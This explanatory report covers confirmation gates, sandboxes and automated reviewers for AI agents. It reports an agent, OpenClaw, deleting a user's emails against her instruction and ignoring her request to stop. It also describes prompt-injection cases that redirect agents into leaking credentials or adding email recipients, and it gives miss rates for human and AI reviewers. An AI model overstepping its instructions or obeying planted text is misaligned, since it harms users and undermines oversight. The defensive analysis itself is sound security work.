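Someone other than the requester can often answer an approval request. In Podala Narasimha's example, an automatic alert about a failing checkout service starts the agent, the agent proposes a restart, and the harness holds the proposal until the engineer on call approves it. AWS recommends setting a time limit on each request and passing unanswered ones to a second reviewer or to management. If nobody answers, the usual default is to block the action.

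If a clean-up job is blocked from deleting anything, the disk will eventually fill. Some of these jobs can use a recoverable action instead, such as moving old files to storage that keeps them for 30 days. Podala Narasimha's agents can also write up a change for someone to review in the morning. For routine work, AWS allows a reviewer to approve a pattern in advance if the approval covers a specific command, set of values or resource, but it advises against approving a whole type of operation. A person still makes the decision, but before the agent starts and without seeing the individual case.

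### When the approver is the person deceived

The hardest objection is that the attacker may have fooled the person who approves the action. This happened in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which Claude sent out a tricked employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same instructions, so the result measures how reliably Claude carried them out, not how often employees fall for such a trick.

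Anthropic thought a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. The team later shared the researcher's text on an internal messaging system, and someone pointed out that some of the company's other agents read those messages. The team then added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

The exercise is further evidence against relying on roles, because the request came from a real employee in a genuine session and would have passed a check of the employee's role. If the attacker had fooled an administrator instead, the agent would have had an administrator's permissions.

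But the exercise also weakens the case for a gate that asks only the user. The confirmation request would have gone to someone who had already agreed to run the instructions. It might still have helped, because "send this credentials file to this outside address" is far more specific than a colleague's request for a favour. The exercise does not show how often employees would notice the difference, so a company should not rely on them noticing to protect its most valuable credentials.

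The action should therefore determine both whether approval is needed and who must give it. The most damaging actions should either require a second approver or be blocked outright.

#### A second approver

NIST's catalogue of security controls lists "dual authorization" separately from role-based access control. The rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. A related rule, in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires both to have the skill to judge whether a change is correct. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

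NIST designed dual authorization to reduce the risk from insiders, and separation of duty has a similar purpose in role-based systems. Both also help against deception, because an attacker has to fool two people. Ferraiolo and colleagues define separation of duty as a set of roles and a number *n*, such that nobody may hold *n* or more of the roles. If the set contains "requests production deletions" and "approves production deletions", and *n* is 2, no administrator can approve their own agent's proposal.

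The second reviewer has to judge the request independently. Suppose, for example, that each reviewer misses one bad request in five. Two independent reviewers would both miss one in 25, but if the second trusts the first, the pair still misses one in five. The second reviewer therefore needs to see the exact action and its target, and should not rely on a colleague's description, which may repeat what the attacker said.

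A second approver makes sense for actions that are rare, have a legitimate purpose and could do severe damage, such as deleting a production database, making a large payment or giving an agent administrator rights. Requiring one for routine email is too slow. NIST also warns organisations to consider the risk of delay when protecting public safety requires an immediate response.

#### An absolute block

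Some actions should be blocked with no option for approval. Sending credentials to an unknown address is one, because an agent almost never has a good reason to do it. The traffic and file limits that would have stopped the February transfer are blocks of this kind.

A block is also better than an approval prompt when the person being asked can't judge the request. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Programmers can usually read the commands that Claude Code proposes, but most office workers can't, so their approval would mean little. Anthropic recommends that administrators set fixed limits for these users.

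Blocks are most practical when there is another way to do the legitimate work. Podala Narasimha can forbid agents to delete production services because people can still make those changes through a reviewed process. Someone also has to be able to alter the block when the company's needs change. That alteration is a change to security settings and a good candidate for a second approver. Otherwise, an attacker who fools one administrator could have the block removed before attempting the forbidden action.

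### Giving the agent its own identity

Much of this is easier if the agent has its own account. If it uses an administrator's account, the database cannot distinguish the agent's deletion requests from the administrator's, so it has to delay all deletions, as Railway does, or none. The logs also cannot show afterwards which of the two was responsible.

NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the person or system that operates them. A company could then withdraw an agent's access without locking out its user, or apply rules only to agents. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes example, the cluster rejects any request from an agent to delete a service or shut it down, but an administrator with the right permissions can still do either by hand.

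A separate identity could bring back the original confused deputy, because an intern might use a powerful agent to exceed the intern's own permissions. Podala Narasimha's solution is a token that names both the user and the agent. The service allows an action only if both have permission for it:

*allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions*

An intern gains no extra permissions by using an agent that has more, and an administrator's support agent cannot delete the customer database if the agent itself lacks that permission. The token the agent presents must name both the user and the agent, because the special rules for agents would not apply if it named only the user.

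Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs and gives each session a token with reduced permissions. That token can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. Anthropic has not decided whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and expects the answer to be a mixture of the two.

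Standards are still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues asked, among other questions, how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of them and is still taking comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

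Even with a good standard, the overlap between the two sets of permissions would include some dangerous actions. An administrator and a database-maintenance agent both need permission to delete databases. Text planted in a log file could still lead the agent to propose deleting the wrong one, even if the token correctly named both the administrator and the agent.

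## How a confirmation gate works

A token that names both the user and the agent can show that a deletion is permitted, but not that anyone wants it, so a person has to confirm the deletion before it runs. Telling the agent to ask first can fail even when nobody is attacking it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of her emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), Yue said the workflow had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. The shortened version no longer contained her instruction.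 She messaged the agent from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer.

Yue's instruction was text in the model's input, so it could work only while it stayed there and the model followed it. A gate in the harness depends on neither condition. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code likewise says that instructions influence what Claude tries to do, while permission rules determine what the harness lets it do.

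Claude Code's automated reviewer is partly exposed to Yue's problem. It blocks actions the user has ruled out in conversation, but it rereads the conversation for those statements at each check, and compaction can remove them. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that has to hold.

### From tool call to record

Suppose the support agent has reproduced a customer's bug and is about to email the customer an explanation with a log file attached. The bug report contained a planted request to copy the reply to a second address, and the model has added that address.

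The gate first intercepts the tool call, before the harness passes anything to the email service. This works only if there is no other way to send the message. If the agent's scripts can contact a mail server directly, their messages will bypass a gate on the email tool, so the sandbox has to block those connections.

Next, the harness works out what the call would do. A recipient called "support-updates" might be a mailing list of 4,000 customers, and the attachment might be a link to a file in another folder. Claude Code follows such links and checks both the path the agent asked for and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, whereas a deny rule applies if either does. Claude Code also splits a chain of commands into its parts, and in Manual mode it asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command. A command meant to empty the folder named by a variable can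 start deleting from the top of the disk if the variable is blank. No allow rule can approve a deletion that Claude Code recognises as having this form.

The harness then applies the company's policy, which can allow the action, deny it or require approval. For email, the company might allow drafts, require approval for sending, and deny any attachment from a folder that holds credentials. AWS advises making this decision with fixed rules. If a language model made it instead, text in the bug report it had read could cause it to classify the email as low-risk. AWS accepts a model's assessment as an extra input if fixed rules check it again. The safest arrangement is probably to let the model add approval requirements but never remove them.

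If the policy requires approval, the harness saves the proposed email and pauses. In one AWS design, the paused job issues a token to a separate approval application. The application shows the request to a reviewer, then uses the token to report the answer. The job resumes only after it receives that answer.

OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends a principle called "What You See Is What You Sign", under which the approver must be able to identify and acknowledge the significant details. Here those are the actual addresses, the full message and the contents of the attachment. The harness could also flag that the second address is not in the customer's account. It should build this display from the call it is about to run, because a manipulated model might describe the email as a routine reply. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*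 reports that approval dialogs in several coding assistants misdescribed the action to be approved. Amazon, Google and Cursor have shipped fixes.

AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. This helps them judge an unfamiliar request, but the reasoning may repeat the attacker's claims. A good display would visibly separate the reasoning from the facts the harness has established.

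The harness must also authenticate the approver. An agent that can type into the approval window might answer its own request. Claude Code's automated reviewer has a rule against this, which treats such typing as the agent changing its own oversight. In the AWS design, the approval application holds the credentials for resuming the job. OWASP warns that developers cannot assume the user's computer is secure, so a company can ask for approval on a separate device for the most damaging actions.

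Authentication shows who answered, but the gate must also tie the answer to one particular action. Banks faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, describes sending the user the details of a single transaction and collecting a response for that transaction only. European payment rules make an authorisation specific to the amount and payee the customer saw.

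A harness can do the same for the email by computing a hash of the addresses, text and attachment. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The harness stores the hash with the approval, then computes it again just before sending and compares the two. If the agent adds a recipient or swaps the log file after the approval, the hashes differ and the approval no longer counts. Claude Code has a narrower check for files. When it opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location it checked, but this does not show that the contents are unchanged.

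After approval, the harness should send the saved email rather than ask the model to write the call again, because the model might write a different one. Here, the reviewer should notice the extra address and refuse. Claude Code lets a user attach a comment to a refusal and passes it to the agent as the reason. The agent could then propose the email again without the extra address, but that would be a new action and need its own approval.

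Finally, the harness records the operation, the decision, who made it, and when the reviewer received and answered the request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also record whether an approval came from the user or from a configuration setting, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. After an incident, investigators can use this record to tell whether a person or a standing rule approved an email. Codex exports these logs only if someone turns the feature on.

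### Why silence should mean refusal

A confirmation gate should block any request that nobody answers. Otherwise, a manipulated agent would only need to make its request while the user was away. Mistakenly blocking an action is also easier to fix than mistakenly allowing it, since an agent can propose an email again in the morning but cannot reliably recall one it sent overnight.

Claude Code applies this even in modes that otherwise rarely interrupt the user. If a command would delete the home folder or another critical location, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command when the time runs out. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. These refusals let an unattended agent continue with other work.

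A missing answer from an automated reviewer should be handled like a missing answer from a person. Codex does not run the action if its reviewer times out or returns output the harness cannot read, and Claude Code blocks actions in similar cases.

The agent needs to know why it was stopped. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when a review times out, Codex tells the agent that this does not prove the action unsafe. After an explicit denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result another way. The agent could ignore that instruction, so Codex also ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

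### How much one approval covers

The narrowest approval covers a single action. It gives the reviewer the most information, but it also produces the most requests, and people become less attentive as requests accumulate. Most products therefore also offer broader approvals.

A confirmation gate can let the user approve a class of actions. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the user can approve that command once or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands that begin the same way. The second choice saves a rule that normally applies to future sessions in that project, whereas a similar approval for editing files expires when the session ends. Claude Code offers these broader choices only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

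ChatGPT's connected apps, which can send email, group actions by risk. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user may be able to approve one action, allow all future low-risk actions through the same account, or always allow supported actions. The last option is unavailable in workspaces managed by an organisation and for actions that need extra safety review.

AWS calls a standing approval a persistent trust grant. It recommends keeping each grant narrow, recording it, and making it revocable. High-risk operations should either be ineligible for one or need renewed confirmation at set intervals.

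For the support agent, a sensible grant might cover a fixed message acknowledging a bug report, sent only to the address on the customer's account. The reviewer knows almost everything about those emails in advance, because only the customer and the ticket number vary. A grant for "sending email" would be a wildcard grant, which AWS advises companies never to issue. It would cover any message to any address, including the planted copy, so no email would reach a reviewer even though the gate still existed.

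A rule that looks ordinary can also act as a wildcard. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so this rule lets the agent do almost anything a computer can do, outside the sandbox. One user had pre-approved a command that starts another agent with no sandbox and no approvals. OpenAI recommends allowing only precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Claude Code suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on and restores them afterwards.

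Even a precise rule for running tests approves whatever the test files contain at that moment, and the agent may have edited them a minute earlier. Such a rule is therefore much safer when combined with a sandbox.

A user who approves a whole plan can see what the agent is trying to achieve more clearly than one who approves separate commands. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally explores the project and writes a plan, but cannot edit the source files until the user approves it. The user then chooses whether to review each edit or hand the remaining decisions to the automated reviewer. The mode they choose determines what may run, and the plan is not a list of permitted actions. A plan to "reproduce the bug and reply to the customer" also omits the most important details of the email, because the agent has not written it yet. Plan approval helps catch a misunderstood task early,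 but external and destructive steps still need their own approval.

The user can also approve actions that the sandbox would otherwise block, such as connecting to a new website or editing a file outside the project folder. In auto mode, a Claude Code command can list the hosts it needs, and approval lets only that command connect to them. A lasting permission for a website would also let later commands send data there.

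### Asking only at the sandbox's edge

Claude Code originally let the agent read files but asked the user to approve nearly every change or command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how a sandbox replaced most of those prompts. Commands can change files in the project folder and connect to approved websites without a prompt. The operating system enforces the file limits, and connections go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. If a command tries to reach a new website, the proxy prompts the user for approval.

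In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The reduction was large because most programming work is reading, editing and testing files in one folder, and a single limit can cover all of that.

OpenAI has published a snapshot with a similar pattern, in which 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and the share of actions needing review depends on the work and the configuration. That share is also a different measure from the 84%, which compares the number of prompts before and after a change.

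Fewer prompts should leave people more attention for each one, although the 84% figure doesn't measure whether they read the remaining prompts more carefully. The method also doesn't catch destructive actions that stay inside the sandbox, such as a command that deletes the whole project folder, including work that exists nowhere else. The support agent's email also bypasses the sandbox if the harness sends it through a separate service.

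When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default ignores a general rule to ask before every command, but it still follows a rule to ask before a particular command, such as pushing code to a shared repository. A company can therefore let routine commands run in the sandbox without approval and require approval only for the deletions, releases and messages named in its rules.

### The settings in Codex and Claude Code

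Codex has separate settings for what commands can reach and when the agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three sandbox modes. "Read-only" allows the agent to inspect files, "workspace-write" also allows edits and routine commands in the project folder, and "danger-full-access" removes the sandbox. The user combines one of these with an approval policy. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under "never", it doesn't ask at all.

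Claude Code controls more of this through a single permission mode, and the sandbox is a separate option. The nearest equivalents are as follows.

| What the user wants | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Approve most commands | Untrusted; edits in the project folder can still run freely | Manual mode, which also asks about edits |
| Work freely in the project folder and ask beyond it | Workspace-write with on-request | Accept-edits mode with the sandbox on |
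| Have a model answer the requests | On-request with auto-review | Auto mode |
| Refuse anything that would need approval | Never, with the sandbox on | Don't-ask mode |
| Remove nearly all checks | Never, with danger-full-access | Bypass-permissions mode |

"Never" appears in the table twice because its effect depends on the sandbox. An action that would need approval fails if there is a sandbox and runs if there isn't. A company that checks only the approval policy could easily confuse a very restrictive set-up with a completely open one.

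Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control, and sends approval requests to the user by default. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, so a company that wants a person to approve particular actions has to add rules for them.

Claude Code checks those rules in a fixed order: deny, then ask, then allow. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. If a company denies all commands for its cloud service, a developer cannot make an exception by allowing one harmless command. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a forgotten exception from allowing commands the company meant to block.

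Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass-permissions, although a user's own add-on can override them in some personal set-ups. By default, add-ons can't do this where a company manages the settings. Denying a whole tool removes it from the model's options, but a rule against a command matches only the command's wording. Denying the support agent its "send" tool is therefore much more reliable than trying to list every command that could send an email.

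Codex has comparable rules for commands. It also always asks for approval before a connected app takes an action that the app labels as destructive. This is a sensible default, but it relies on the app's developer to add the label.

Administrators can fix some of these choices for everyone. OpenAI (2026) requires its staff to run Codex in read-only or workspace-write mode, so they can't remove the sandbox to avoid the prompts. It also blocks certain websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

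### When settings load before consent

A confirmation gate can't stop anything that happens before it is active. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before working in it, because a project's settings can include commands that run automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a folder's contents before the user had answered. In the clearest case, it read the project's settings during startup, so a stranger's project could run code on the user's machine without consent.

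The trust prompt failed as a boundary, and the model's behaviour played no part. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by waiting until the user accepts the prompt before reading or running the project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

The prompt now also lists the permissions the project would grant itself, so the user can review them first. Rules that only restrict the agent apply immediately, since a stranger gains nothing by adding them. Automated runs, which have no user present, never show the prompt. In those runs, Claude Code ignores a project's own allow rules unless someone has already trusted that exact folder, but some other project settings can still take effect. Anthropic therefore tells users to decide what an unfamiliar project may run before they start an automated run in it.

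## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

Even a confirmation gate that loads in time and shows the right details depends on the person who answers it. In a large test published in August 2026, people approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands they saw. Claude Code's automated reviewer let through about one in nine.

### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic published this test when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its plans. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each answer, and Anthropic compared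 them with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%) and the automated reviewer in 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the tester and the reviewer both blocked the command in 137 cases and both allowed it in 110.

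| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A gate that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the automated reviewer alone, a gain of about half a percentage point, and 800 more than the person alone.

The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it missed. If the testers' and reviewer's mistakes had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous.

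Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many approval requests. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Asking less often would help, but these testers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

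The experiment has several limits. Nobody's own code or customers were at risk, so the testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. All the commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test borderline cases, where people and models have to work out what the user wanted. The published results give no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a change that lets customers run agents for longer.

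The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these limits to reverse when the dangers are obvious and the users are hurried. The result is much weaker evidence about an on-call engineer who knows the database and gets one deletion request a week.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article. These high rates don't prove that people are inattentive, because most requests are harmless. If the support agent makes 1,000 requests and two are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of the requests, only slightly fewer than the 100% approved by someone who clicks without reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, also approves about 99% of the requests it gets. To measure attention, an experimenter has to include requests that are known to be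 dangerous, as the August study did.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic thinks this suggests that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

People can also supervise an agent without reading each prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users both auto-approved actions and interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but badly for a deletion that takes a second, as Summer Yue found when she had to run to her computer.

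The number of people who stop answering approval prompts is better evidence that the prompts are failing. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass-permissions mode, with nearly all checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

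*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example by showing a script's name but not what it would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Because all the reports involve damage, they can't show how often automatic approval ends well, but they suggest that many people had stopped using the approval gate by the time it could have helped them.

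Anthropic also compared real sessions in the two modes. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had already been flagged by its safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session on the 0-to-10 scale described earlier. Serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level tested.

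Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who chose auto mode may have had different jobs or habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the auto mode figure would fall if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode. A "manual" session can include broad allow rules, which auto mode suspends, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have reached a person.

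### Independent studies of human reviewers

Researchers outside the AI companies have found that people catch more than 13.6%, though in conditions that made it easier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the file it is about to send contains the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

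Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

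Better information made a large difference, and most of the improvement came from simply showing the relevant facts. Organising them around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening). When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens.

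Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests. They had only 12 decisions to make and no coding job to finish, and they had good reason to be suspicious because half the requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary work.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people with no software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

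People who answered all 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. A second group answered only the ten requests that a model passed on. These included all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people's decisions more careful. The prompts apparently used the same neutral descriptions as in the first group, without explaining why the model had stopped the action.

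A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Part of the comparison with the other groups is weaker because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone.

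Overreach in this study is not always dangerous. In every group, more than 80% of the people asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many travellers would welcome. Far fewer let it announce publicly that the user was away. Some people therefore approved an action because they had changed their minds about what the agent should do, rather than because they hadn't read what they were approving.

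Professional developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. Reviewing code does not cover the same risks as reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

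Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about an incident presumably doesn't cause carelessness, but the result is discouraging for companies that hope to fix approval fatigue with training.

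Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They argue that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. If the support agent's user approves 50 routine emails in a row, that is weak evidence that they want the agent to send the next one without asking.

### How automated reviewers work

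In auto mode, Claude Code first applies fixed rules and lets through actions it considers safe, such as reading a file. It sends everything else to a separate model, which in Anthropic's March design decides in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 simulated data leaks. A company protecting something irreplaceable might prefer the stricter filter, but developers who had one action in twelve wrongly blocked would soon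 look for a way to turn it off.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and it removes tool results because planted text usually arrives in them. The reviewer therefore lacks some useful facts. For example, if the user says "cancel my job", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it.

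The automated reviewer did worse at catching cases where Claude went too far when Anthropic gave it more information. Showing it only the tool calls reduced misses but made it block actions users had clearly asked for.

When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task against what the user wrote before handing it over. When the work comes back, it also reviews the second agent's actions, in case something that agent read has redirected it.

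According to OpenAI, the reviewer in Codex's Auto-review is a second Codex agent that typically sees the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. This context should help it judge what an action will affect, but it also exposes the reviewer to any text planted in the tool results.

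In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 that needed review and denied the other seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user had three requests to answer instead of 720.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer receives the approval but checks the action again, and can still deny it if the policy rules out an override. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

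### Why the reported miss rates differ

OpenAI measured usability and safety separately. In a sample of requests from real traffic within the company that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. This measures how rarely the reviewer rejects requests that users approve, but it doesn't show that the approvals were right, because the users may not have read the requests carefully.

To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly artificial cases, since real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of cases of the agent going too far, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code, revealing secrets or uploading data. This fell to 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and tampering, though OpenAI regards most of the additional misses as minor.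 On a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1%. A run in that test counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even if an earlier harmful action got through.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst published result for auto mode. It used 128 prompts for routine infrastructure work in which the user's aim was clear but the request didn't say how much the agent should touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the proper scope.

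Part of the problem was that auto mode ran 93 of the 253 actions without sending them to the reviewer. Among the 160 actions it did see, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. It therefore blocked dangerous and acceptable actions at about the same rate, roughly three in ten, so a block in these scenarios was almost no evidence that an action was dangerous.

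| Test of an automated reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues, April: simulated injections, three types | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, March: simulated data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August: attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April: simulated cases of going too far | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March: real cases of going too far | 17% |
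| Ji and colleagues, April: ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% |

Miss rates are highest where the danger depends on what the user meant. A deletion during a clean-up job may be exactly what the user wanted or far more, and the command looks the same either way, whereas an upload of passwords to an unknown address looks wrong whoever asked for it. Anthropic found this pattern in its own 17% miss rate. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said had authorised the action. Attempts to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions did more harm than good.

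That 17% is also based on only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Because people had noticed all of these dangers, the sample can't show whether the reviewer does better or worse than people.

Ji and colleagues don't see their result as contradicting Anthropic's, because they chose difficult cases on purpose. Their result also doesn't show that people would do better, since a user who types a vague request may well approve a vague interpretation of it. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the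 reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw fell from 12% to 7%.

Even if a reviewer misses only 7% of forbidden actions, an agent that makes three independent attempts would get at least one through about 20% of the time, so both products limit how many times an agent can be denied.

Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested complete products for Anthropic with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains most of this, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with auto mode off. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic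 published these figures. Willison hoped the Claude result was right but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Who should guard irreversible actions

The case for automated review is that many developers approve commands by habit or turn the prompts off, and a reviewer that stops 89% of clearly dangerous commands is much better than either. Unlike a person, it doesn't tire after 50 prompts, and developers are much less tempted to bypass the gate. OpenAI also argues that frequent approval requests harm security by pushing users towards full access and overly broad rules.

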